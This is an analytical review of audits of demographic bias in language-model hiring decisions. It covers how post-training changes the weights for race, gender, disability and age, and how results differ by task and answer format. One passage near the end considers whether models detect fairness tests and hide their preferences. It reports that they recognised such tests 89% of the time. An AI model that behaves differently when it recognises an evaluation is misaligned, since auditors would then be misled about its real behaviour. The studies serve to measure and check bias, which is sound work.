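The directions of these changes are the same whether the yardstick is experience or any of the other four qualifications, because the disability weight grew by a smaller factor than all five qualification weights, and the weights for women and Black applicants grew by a larger factor. Adding a separate term for applicants who have never had a job changes the levels but not the pattern. With that term, the female advantage rises from 0.39 to 0.49 years after post-training, and the disability penalty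 falls from 0.54 to 0.30 years.

By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the drop in the disability penalty is about three standard errors, which is probably more than chance. The rises for women and Black applicants are each less than one standard error, so they could easily be noise. These standard errors also ignore differences between models, and ten pairs from three developers is a small sample.

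The trade-off between experience and education is about as stable. A year of experience is worth 4.4 years of education in the base models and 4.1 in the finished ones. But the preference for experience looks much stronger after post-training. When one applicant has two more years of experience and the other has two more years of education, the base models pick the more experienced one 54% of the time, and the finished models in the matched pairs do so 65% of the time. (The 69% given earlier for this comparison comes from all 20 finished models, including the GPT and Gemini ones.)

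### What the larger weights do to applicants

The larger weights can still harm applicants, because a less random model acts on its preferences more often. In 1,000 contests between a man and a woman with identical résumés, the base models' weights imply that women win 13 more than men, and the finished models' weights imply 63 more. In 1,000 contests against otherwise identical rivals, disabled applicants win 17 fewer than their rivals with base models and 44 fewer with finished ones.

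These figures are for ties, where identity matters most. If the rival has ten more years of experience, changing an applicant from a man to a woman raises the applicant's chance of being picked by about 0.5 percentage points with a base model and only 0.2 with a finished one, because the difference in experience almost determines the finished model's choice. Post-training therefore increases the effect of identity when applicants are closely matched and reduces it when one is much better qualified.

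Selection rates are the better measure for an applicant, employer or regulator who wants to know how often identity changes the outcome, and by that measure Wang and colleagues are right that the disability penalty got worse. The ratios are better for judging whether post-training increased the weight the models give identity relative to everything else on the résumé. For disability, post-training appears to have reduced that relative weight.

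### Changes that reduced randomness can't explain

Post-training multiplied the weights by factors ranging from 2.5 for disability to 5.1 for race. If it only made models less random, every weight would grow by the same factor. The factors also differ among the qualifications. A standard deviation of GPA was worth 1.5 years of experience in the base models and 1.2 in the post-trained ones, so GPA came to matter somewhat less relative to experience.

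The clearest departure from uniform scaling is in how gender interacts with occupation. Wang and colleagues also let the weight on being a woman vary with the share of women in the job. In the base models, for an occupation with average pay and employment, this weight was about zero (−0.002) in the most male-dominated jobs and 0.052 in the most female-dominated ones. In the post-trained models, the weights were 0.109 and 0.146. Multiplying the base weights by four would have left the first near zero, so post-training must have added a preference for women that applies across occupations.

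The disability penalty, by contrast, rose much more where disabled workers are most common (from 0.038 to 0.125) than where they are rarest (from 0.031 to 0.050). Even the larger increase was proportionally smaller than the increase in the weight on experience.

### A second comparison, with names and ages

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) independently compared the base and finished versions of ten open models from ten developers. Each version chose between two short profiles for vacancies in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They repeated each choice 20 times, ten in each order, to get a callback rate. They kept the temperature at 1 throughout, so differences in that setting can't explain the results.

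Compared with their base versions, post-trained models' choices shifted toward Black applicants by 1.5 percentage points and toward female applicants by 1.1. For comparison, the weights from Wang and colleagues imply shifts of about 1.9 and 2.5 points when the rival applicant is equally good. Bone and colleagues found that a few models produced most of the post-training shift. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the race effect disappears. Without Nemotron Nano 3, the gender effect falls to 0.5 points but remains significant.

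Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were unusual in that their base versions called back applicants with Black names about 7 points less often, while whether an applicant's skills matched the vacancy had little or no effect. After post-training, the race gap was close to zero in both models, and matching skills had a large effect. Making the base models less random without changing anything else would have widened the gap. The model had to answer with the chosen applicant's name, so one possible explanation is that a base model may favour whichever name is more common in ordinary text. If so, one effect of post-training was to make the model answer the question.

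The most consistent change concerned age, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The penalty for older applicants grew in eight of the ten models, and its average rose from 2.1 points to 5.7, a factor of 2.7. Across the same ten models, the average weight on matching skills grew by a factor of 2.3, and the average weight on a matching job title by a factor of 1.9. Most of the growth in the age penalty is therefore in line with a general increase in the models' responsiveness, with perhaps a little extra. Bone and colleagues also report that the share of variation in callback rates explained by qualifications rose from 9.3% to 16.5%, while the share explained by race, gender and age together rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%.

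When many employers use similar models, greater responsiveness also leaves more applicants likely to be rejected by nearly all of them. Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded when at least nine of the ten models call that applicant back less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% with base models and 17.3% with post-trained ones, mainly because the post-trained models agree more about who is better qualified. With post-trained models, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An age penalty that is modest in any one model therefore accumulates for someone who applies to many employers.

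### Which stage of post-training matters

Researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each training stage, to separate the effects of instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. AI2 publishes these checkpoints for its Olmo models, and Bone and colleagues ran their hiring test on the 32-billion-parameter version.

| Olmo 3 | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Finished |
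|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on matching skills | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.27 | 2.38 |
| Older applicant (points) | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| Woman's name (points) | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Black name (points) | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Instruction tuning accounted for about 60% of the increase in the weight on skills and preference tuning for about 30%. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, changed very little. The age penalty doubled during instruction tuning and then fell slightly, so Bone and colleagues name instruction tuning as the likely source of the age bias.

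The scale problem applies here too. The age penalty divided by the weight on matching skills is 0.039 in the base model, 0.052 after instruction tuning, 0.041 after preference tuning and 0.039 in the finished model. Relative to skills, the finished Olmo penalises age as much as the base model did. Instruction tuning raised the relative penalty, and preference tuning reversed most of that increase by increasing the weight on skills.

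Olmo's small advantage for Black names vanished at the first stage, and its advantage for women's names did not change. Wang and colleagues' pooled results suggest that both should have grown. Olmo may be unusual, or names may work differently from explicit statements of race and gender, but it's hard to tell from one model.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) also found the biggest change at instruction tuning, in the smaller Olmo 3 model. Each checkpoint wrote short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't specify the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times in the finished model. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily, so only the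 first jump is clear. Some of that jump may come from the prompt, because the base model was given an unfinished first-person description to continue, while the others were given an instruction.

The narratives resemble the hiring results in one respect, although writing about an imaginary nurse is very different from choosing between two applicants. Female characters became more common in every occupation, but the base model's ordering of occupations persisted, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women.

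Learned preferences can also come from stages other than instruction tuning. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, traced a different preference in Olmo, for harmless tasks over harmful ones, to preference tuning. The stage responsible therefore needs to be tested separately for each effect.

### Stereotypes that hardly move

Research on stereotypes in general seems at first to contradict Wang and colleagues. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, including Olmo 2 models after every stage of post-training. Its benchmarks pair a sentence that expresses a stereotype with one that reverses it, and the score is how often the model assigned the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, this score rose most steeply in about the first 7% of pre-training,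 then stayed roughly level through all the later stages, with minor shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. The score counts how often one sentence is more probable than the other but ignores the size of the difference, so a general rise in decisiveness would leave it unchanged. Yahia and colleagues also measured the size of the preference in three small models, and it changed only modestly. For occupational stereotypes, it rose by 14% in Olmo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. These changes are much smaller than the fourfold increases in the hiring weights.

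Post-training plausibly leaves most of a model's associations in place and changes how strongly the model acts on what it reads when someone asks for a decision. Fuentes and Mueller's internal measurements fit this reading. Instruction tuning generally raised people's scores on their measure of attributed expertise, but the demographic groups stayed in largely the same order. There were exceptions, such as a lower score for White people in one tuned Gemma model. None of the models was choosing between applicants in these tests, so the link to hiring remains a guess.

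### Tuning a model on biased preferences

Stage-by-stage comparisons show when a change happens, but researchers have to alter the training data to show that a particular kind of data can cause it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues did this for preference tuning in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), using a task close to hiring. A model had to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Only the name and pronouns in the person's description varied.

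The researchers started with preference labels, which mark the better of two answers. If a label went against the gender stereotype, they flipped it with a probability that they raised step by step. They then trained a reward model to predict the labels, used it to select the best answer to each prompt, and tuned the language model on the selected answers.

With a standard reward model, the more labels the researchers had flipped, the more often the tuned model recommended the stereotypical job. It also began to recommend films along gender lines, although it had received no training on films. With a reward model that could only add up scores on a fixed list of behaviours, such as accuracy and helpfulness, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little. The main results are for the open model GPT-OSS 20B, and those for a Gemma and a Qwen model were similar.

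Biased preference data can produce biased recommendations, even in areas the data never covered. But Gaebler and colleagues added the bias themselves, so their experiment does not measure how much bias there is in the data developers use.

Existing reward models provide some indirect evidence on this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 significantly favoured occupational stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the anti-stereotype in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. The seven that favoured the anti-stereotype were the seven highest-ranked models on a standard quality benchmark.

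The result for race would fit preference tuning that pushed models to favour Black applicants. The result for gender fits less well with a preference for gender stereotypes, which should help women in nursing and men in engineering. The finished models in Wang and colleagues' experiment instead favour women in both male- and female-dominated jobs.

### The explanation from training data

Wang and colleagues propose that disabled applicants fare worst because post-training data contain less about disability. To test this, they had language models classify the safety examples in Olmo 3's instruction-tuning set. These examples teach Olmo 3 how to handle harmful or sensitive requests. The classifications agreed with human ones at least 97% of the time for every group.

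Disability came up in 4.6% of the safety examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The gap was wider for examples about how people in a group are or should be treated, where disability had 22% fewer than gender and 33% fewer than race. It was wider still for examples that advocate the group's equal standing, where disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

They also compared the internal states of the finished and base versions of the larger Olmo model. They gave each version pairs of résumés in which both applicants were White men without a disability, then changed one label for the first applicant, for instance to "disabled". At every layer, they measured how far this change moved the model's internal state towards the answer "1", which selects that applicant. The difference between the finished and base versions is the shift due to post-training. At the final layer,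 this shift was +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, it was +0.094 for gender, +0.184 for race and +0.049 for disability. Disability also had the least favourable average shift in the smaller Olmo model and in a large Qwen model.

The layer measurements are weaker evidence than they may seem. Near the end of the network, the internal state nearly determines the answer, so the final-layer figures largely repeat the finding that the model is less favourable to disabled applicants. They are also raw differences between a more decisive model and a less decisive one, so the scale problem applies here too. The average shift for disability across the network was positive, meaning that post-training moved that label in a favourable direction, but less than the other two.

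The data counts cover only 5% of the instruction-tuning examples and none of the preference or reinforcement-learning data. They describe one model family, whereas the hiring results come from several. With only three groups, the same group would be last in both lists a third of the time even if the data had no effect. The other two groups are in a different order in each list, since the safety data have more about the treatment of race than of gender, but post-training raised the weight on being a woman more than the weight on being Black.

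Gadhia and colleagues searched the same instruction-tuning set in full and found that words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men, while mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men. They judged that neither fact could explain a related result, the rise in female characters after instruction tuning.

If post-training had multiplied the base models' disability penalty by the same factor as the weight on experience, the penalty would have reached 0.147. It was 0.087, so something in post-training seems to have offset about 40% of the expected penalty. By the same calculation, the weights for women and Black applicants were each only about 0.02 higher than expected. Relative to a general increase in decisiveness, disabled applicants gained the most from post-training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if disability examples were scarce.

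Wang and colleagues' explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not retrain any models. It can be tested directly, since Olmo's data and training recipe are public. Researchers could add disability examples to the safety data or remove some, repeat the instruction tuning, and run the hiring choices again.

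## Different judgements of identical qualifications by race, gender and disability

Correspondence audits measure the direct demographic effect, the change in a judgement when only the identity cue changes. When the model answers yes or no, only pairs that receive different answers contribute to this effect. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The model accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The effect is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

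A gap in ratings between groups of real applicants doesn't by itself show that a model judges identical qualifications differently, because the groups may also differ in their qualifications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. (This study is separate from the preference-tuning experiment by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues.) A larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of White applicants got a 5, but a larger share of White applicants got at least a 4. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones couldn't show whether the model was responding to race or to teaching experience.

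Results differ even among audits that isolate the direct effect. Depending on the study, language models favour White men, favour women and Black applicants, or treat everyone alike.

### Early findings

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. A screener can rank résumés by how closely their lists match a job description's list, without asking a model any question. The researchers put names associated with Black or White men or women on 554 public résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each job.

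White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men did worst. White men had the advantage over them in every combination of model and occupation. The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, so it measures how consistently the models preferred White names, not how strongly.

The result also depends on how common the names are. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the names of Black men, which roughly matches the relative sizes of the two groups in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed: Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models apparently respond to how common a name is as well as to the race it suggests. Names common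 among a minority will often be rarer overall, so the main test is probably closer to what applicants would experience, but its 85.1% figure does not measure the response to race alone.

Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the same year. They made eight versions of each teacher's application, one for each combination of two genders and four races, by changing the name, title, pronouns and college. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then summarised and rated each version. Across the models, women scored moderately higher than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than White ones, although the differences were smaller in Mistral's models.

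The pattern persisted on GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompts, when they provided résumés without interview transcripts, and when they replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Either study alone would lead a reader to expect the wrong result from the other, but the two don't strictly contradict each other, since embedding models match texts while the models in the teacher study gave opinions about applicants.

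### Fourteen models answering yes or no

Gao and colleagues provide the largest set of comparable estimates. They tested 14 models, released by eight developers between May 2023 and April 2026, on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. Each advertisement had four pairs of profiles, and each model judged one profile at a time. The researchers also ran a gender test with 48,048 pairs on 13 of the models.

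GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White names, and its gap was somewhat larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, and two showed no clear difference.

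| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The largest race gap, 3.01 points for Black names, came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. A much larger Meta model, Llama 3.3 70B, had no clear race gap. An employer therefore can't infer a model's behaviour from its developer or from general claims about recent models.

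Average gaps also understate how often a name changes the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because they went in both directions, but an applicant who loses a phone screen because of a name is still harmed.

Gao and colleagues report that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women. They suggest that post-training pushed both preferences in the same direction. Claude 3 Haiku fits this explanation poorly, because it has by far the largest gender gap but no clear race gap.

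### Pooled effects when the résumé states identity

Wang and colleagues stated identity outright on the résumés and made the models choose between two applicants. In results pooled over their 20 finished models, the odds of being picked were 13% higher for women than for otherwise identical men, 8% higher for Black applicants than for White ones, and 6% lower for disabled applicants than for those without a disability. At these odds, women win about 53% of evenly matched contests, Black applicants 52% and disabled applicants 48%.

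All 20 models favoured women and all but two favoured Black applicants. Some models favoured disabled applicants and others penalised them, so the average effect of −6% does not describe individual models well. The effects of race, gender and disability were additive, with no significant interactions. A Black woman had about 22% higher odds than a White man with the same qualifications. The lack of interactions differs from Wilson and Caliskan's results, in which Black men did worse than separate effects of race and gender would predict.

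The advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations. It was about 0.12 in log odds at average pay and rose by 0.023 for each standard deviation increase in log hourly wages, so it was not limited to low-paid work traditionally done by women.

Compared with the human employers in the meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues, the models show a racial gap in the opposite direction, a disability gap less than half as large and a larger advantage for women.

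Wang and colleagues describe the models' preferences as comparable to between six months and a year of additional education. That makes them sound substantial. Dividing the same coefficients by the weight on experience gives a different impression:

| Group | Difference in odds | Equivalent in education | Equivalent in experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +13% | 11.7 months | 2.7 months |
| Black applicants | +8% | 7.8 months | 1.8 months |
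| Disabled applicants | −6% | 6.5 months | 1.5 months |

Both columns are correct. They differ because a year of education counts for only about a quarter as much as a year of experience. The experience figures are somewhat uncertain, since including the separate term for applicants who have never worked raises the advantage for women from under three months of experience to about four.

It is more useful to compare the advantage for women with whichever qualification separates the applicants. New graduates on a shortlist may have the same degree and no work history, so grades are a better comparison for them. The advantage equals a quarter of a standard deviation in GPA, or a little under a fifth of a grade point. That could easily decide between two similar graduates, but it would rarely matter between a graduate and someone with several years in the job.

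### Lower salary estimates for women

A preference for women in selection doesn't carry over to pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 public résumés. They created 12 versions of each résumé with the same work history, education and skills, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) evaluated every version both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior human-resources expert with fairness training.

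The average estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year.

Not all of this is a direct demographic effect, because the male and female versions also described the applicant differently. Besides a name, a title such as "Mr." and pronouns, each version contained an adjective, a phrase about leadership and a sentence about colleagues. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". A model could reasonably predict higher pay for a technical lead than for a people manager, whatever their gender.

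Keita and colleagues separated the two influences using White and Black versions of 300 of the résumés. They combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with both the male and female descriptions. They tested four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The table gives the increase in estimated salary from switching either the name, title and pronouns or the descriptions to the male form, as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions.

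| Model | Recruiter: name, title and pronouns | Recruiter: descriptions | Senior expert: name, title and pronouns | Senior expert: descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | −0.19 (not significant) | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45 (not significant) | +1.51 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47 (not significant) | +2.85 |

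The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in four, where they accounted for between 32% and 59% of the total gap. That range overstates their typical share because it leaves out the cases where their effect was too small to detect. Averaged over all eight cases, the name, title and pronouns added about 0.8%, roughly 30% of the combined gap, and the descriptions added about 1.8%.

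The larger part could still disadvantage women. Wilson and Caliskan cite research showing that words such as "cared" and "volunteered" appear more often in women's résumés, and words such as "repaired" and "competed" in men's. If models attach lower salaries to the language women tend to use, women will get lower estimates even when names have no effect. However, Keita and colleagues generated their descriptions with a language model and always matched them to the stereotype. Real applicants follow it less consistently, so the 1.8% does not estimate what women lose through their own wording.

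The role assigned to the models made little consistent difference. Describing the model as a fairness-trained expert did not remove the overall gap, although the effect of the name, title and pronouns was significant for only one model in that role, compared with three in the recruiter role. Telling the models to judge by the name alone usually widened the gap, to as much as 4.5%. An employer would have little reason to use that instruction, which practically amounts to telling a model that the name is relevant.

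The results for race are less consistent. When the models acted as recruiters, Llama showed no significant differences between racial groups, while GPT-3.5 showed them in 19 of 30 comparisons. Asian versions got the highest estimates on average, and White and Native American versions the lowest. But each racial group also had its own sentence about affiliations, and for some groups languages, which a model might count as a qualification. When asked to identify the group, models were right about White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell, so these results don't show much about how the models treat White applicants.

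### Model age

Gao and colleagues' results most directly suggest the model's age as the explanation. But this explanation rests on one model from 2023, and other studies of that model have conflicting results.

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Accept or reject entry-level applicants | Favoured men | Favoured White names |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teachers from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants |
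| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Favoured men | Depended on the groups compared |

The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, which could explain some of their disagreement. Still, if 2023 models generally favoured White men, the teacher study should have found at least a slight preference for them.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which is based on a 2024 thesis, covers seven models from that period or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Taken together, these models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. A preference for women in hiring decisions was therefore already common among older models, which is further evidence against a simple change between generations.

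Model age could still explain part of the change in race gaps. A proper test would run several models from 2023 and several from each later year on the same prompt and profiles. Many of the older models have been withdrawn, so researchers may no longer be able to test them all.

### Names and stated identity

A model might respond differently to explicitly stated identity than to a name. It could treat the statement as sensitive and favour the disadvantaged group, while a name influences its judgements less visibly. This would fit the results of Wang and colleagues, who stated identity and found an advantage for Black applicants, and of Wilson and Caliskan, who used names and mostly found a disadvantage for them.

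For gender, a direct comparison suggests that an explicit cue changes the size of the effect more than its direction. Gerszberg and colleagues compared common male and female names with gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. Women got higher ratings for their qualifications in both cases, but the advantage was larger with pronouns. In two of the models, the pay gap in favour of men was also about twice as large with pronouns.

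Other studies that indicated gender only through names also found that models favoured women. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.20). The gap was clearest in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and not significant in Llama 3.3 70B. It appeared in both finance and healthcare, and for both senior and junior jobs.

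The models also favoured women in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions. This fits a general tendency in the models better than imitation of local hiring, which might have led them to favour men.

There is less evidence on race. Gao and colleagues used names instead of stating race and still found that most recent models favoured Black applicants, so a résumé doesn't have to state race to produce that result. But no study here gave the same models the same résumés with race stated in one version and suggested by a name in the other. A name may also suggest social class, or fail to suggest a race at all, and either could make its effect differ from that of stating race.

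### The output requested

Gerszberg and colleagues asked the same models three separate questions about the same résumés: how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire the person, and what pay to offer. Women generally did better on the first two, but every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less pay on average. The models, résumés and names were the same for all three questions, so the choice of them can't explain why the pay results differed from the other two.

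Averaged over industries, the pay gap the paper found between men and women was under three cents on the dollar, in line with the 1% to 3% that Keita and colleagues found later. The paper's most striking figure, an offer of 89 cents to women for every dollar to men, comes from only one model, one industry and a prompt that told the model to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion.

Models may prefer women but offer them less because the two questions draw on different material. A question about whom to hire resembles the discussions of fairness used in post-training. A question about salary resembles a request for a market estimate, and men earn more than women in the labour market. A model could therefore reproduce the pay gap as a prediction without rating the women as less able. This is speculation, but it would explain why the reversal appears so regularly. Whatever the cause, the lower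 offers would be just as harmful to women if an employer used them.

The effect of race is similarly inconsistent across tasks and models. A model can also favour one disadvantaged group and penalise another in the same task. In a 2025 study by An and colleagues, cited by Keita and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

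### Forced choice

A forced choice can bring out weak preferences. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six small open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". They described the two as equally qualified and provided no résumés, so gender was nearly the only difference the models could use.

The share of women picked ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma 2. When nothing else separates the candidates, even a slight preference can decide almost every case, so Ministral would not necessarily reject nearly every woman in practice.

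Wang and colleagues also tested one of the six models, Llama 3.1 8B. It picked women 41% of the time for the Indian advertisements, but favoured them when it compared full résumés for American jobs. Both experiments stated gender and forced a choice, so the change in direction must depend on whether qualifications were given, the country, the occupations or the wording of the prompt.

In the Indian experiment, the models tended to pick men for construction and women for personal care. After Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it picked women half the time, most models still recommended women for lower-paid jobs. Advertised pay was about 9% to 57% lower in the jobs for which these models chose women. Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern. In Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models favoured women more in better-paid occupations. A model that has no real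 qualifications to compare may rely on what it associates with the job.

### A direct test of answer formats

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the answer format can reverse the direction of bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications differed only in the applicants' names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed.

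None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and the answer format did not detectably change the effect of race. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants on the five-point scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). In the yes-or-no format, their acceptance rate was 0.2 percentage points lower (interval 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher). A larger follow-up found practically no racial difference in hiring ranks. A candidate's position in the list affected ranking at least as much as any demographic factor did.

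These effects are much smaller than Wang and colleagues' results would predict if applied directly. At Vohra and Ravikiran's acceptance rate of 56%, a weight of +0.079 for Black applicants would raise the rate by about 1.9 points for applicants near the threshold. Names may be a weaker cue than a stated race, and the newer models may have weaker preferences. There were also only 12 basic hiring profiles, and if most were clear acceptances or rejections, a name could rarely have changed the answer.

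The result doesn't rule out bias in individual models. Qwen3.5-397B, which this study also tested, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' study. A gap of that size in one of five models would change their average by only about 0.2 points, which is at the edge of the interval.

It also does not test forced choice, since the models could always declare a tie. They declared one every time the applications were identical apart from the names. They also declared ties when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show special caution about race. A model that would call two applicants equal may still pick the woman or the Black applicant slightly more often if the prompt requires a choice. Some of the effect that Wang and colleagues measured could therefore disappear if employers allowed ties.

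Models might also hide a preference when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models nearly identical applications side by side and asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To make the test less obvious, the researchers also had the models rank applicants of different quality, balancing the names so that every group got strong and weak profiles equally often. The models then mentioned a bias test in only 2% of open answers, and there was still no significant racial difference, so concealment is unlikely to explain the null result on ranking.

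Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, which found that adding realistic context to the prompt produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, even with simple instructions against bias. That is several times the largest gap in most of the other audits. Audits that use short, artificial prompts may therefore understate the gaps that arise when an employer gives a model a full description of its company and hiring process.

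Audits disagree about whether models favour men or women. The best-supported explanation is that the audits requested different outputs, because the same models favoured one gender in hiring and the other in pay. For race, the choice of model clearly affects the results, while the roles of model age and stated identity remain uncertain. Allowing or forbidding ties probably affects how large a preference looks, but it can't explain why one audit finds a preference for men and another finds a preference for women.

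### Disability, age and caste

Far fewer studies cover disability than race or gender. In an early test by Kate Glazko and colleagues, which Wilson and Caliskan describe, ChatGPT ranked résumés that listed a disability-related award first in only 25% of cases. An award should normally help an applicant, so this result suggests a considerable penalty for the association with disability.

Wang and colleagues found a much milder average penalty of 6%, but the two results are hard to compare. Their experiment used newer models and applicants who declared a disability without saying what it was. A model may react differently to blindness, depression or a mobility impairment. It may also react differently to a bare declaration than to an award that makes disability part of someone's professional record. The 6% is also an average over models with effects in both directions, so a disabled applicant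 screened by one particular model could face a larger penalty.

Models' stated opinions about age can differ from their hiring choices. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on opposing statements about whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned slightly towards older workers. Mistral Large, for instance, rejected both statements, but rejected the one favouring younger workers more strongly. However, when Bone and colleagues had models choose between applicants, the models disadvantaged older applicants. This is the more relevant test for screening, and a model's stated view would have been misleading here.

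Research on caste in India has produced mixed results. *Invisible Filters* (2025) varied the caste, region and gender that names suggested in Indian interview transcripts. Neither caste nor region significantly affected any of the four models' scores, and small effects of gender did not hold up in follow-up comparisons. Roy and colleagues also found no significant effect of caste-associated surnames on scores or shortlisting, but they cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often. A surname can point to different castes in different parts of India, so a null result may mean that the model ignored caste or that it did not infer caste from the name.

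## The same qualification counted differently for different groups

Most audits compare averages, and two groups can get the same average from a screener that treats them differently. Suppose a screener gives men 40 points plus 4 for each year of experience, and women 50 points plus 2 for each year. If male and female applicants both average five years of experience, both groups average 60 points and an audit finds no gap.

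Two invented candidates, Mark and Maria, have identical résumés. With one year of experience each, Maria scores 52 and Mark scores 44. With nine years each, Maria scores 68 and Mark scores 76. An employer who interviews everyone with at least 65 points therefore requires 6.25 years of experience from men and 7.5 from women.

A difference between groups in how much the same qualification counts is a differential return. Here it is −2 points a year for women. Researchers estimate it by adding an interaction term to the usual regression:

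score = starting score + *a* × experience + *b* × woman + *c* × (experience × woman)

"Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. In the example, *a* is 4, *b* is +10 and *c*, the differential return, is −2. The term *b* is the gap between a woman and a man who both have no experience, not the average gap among these applicants, which is zero.

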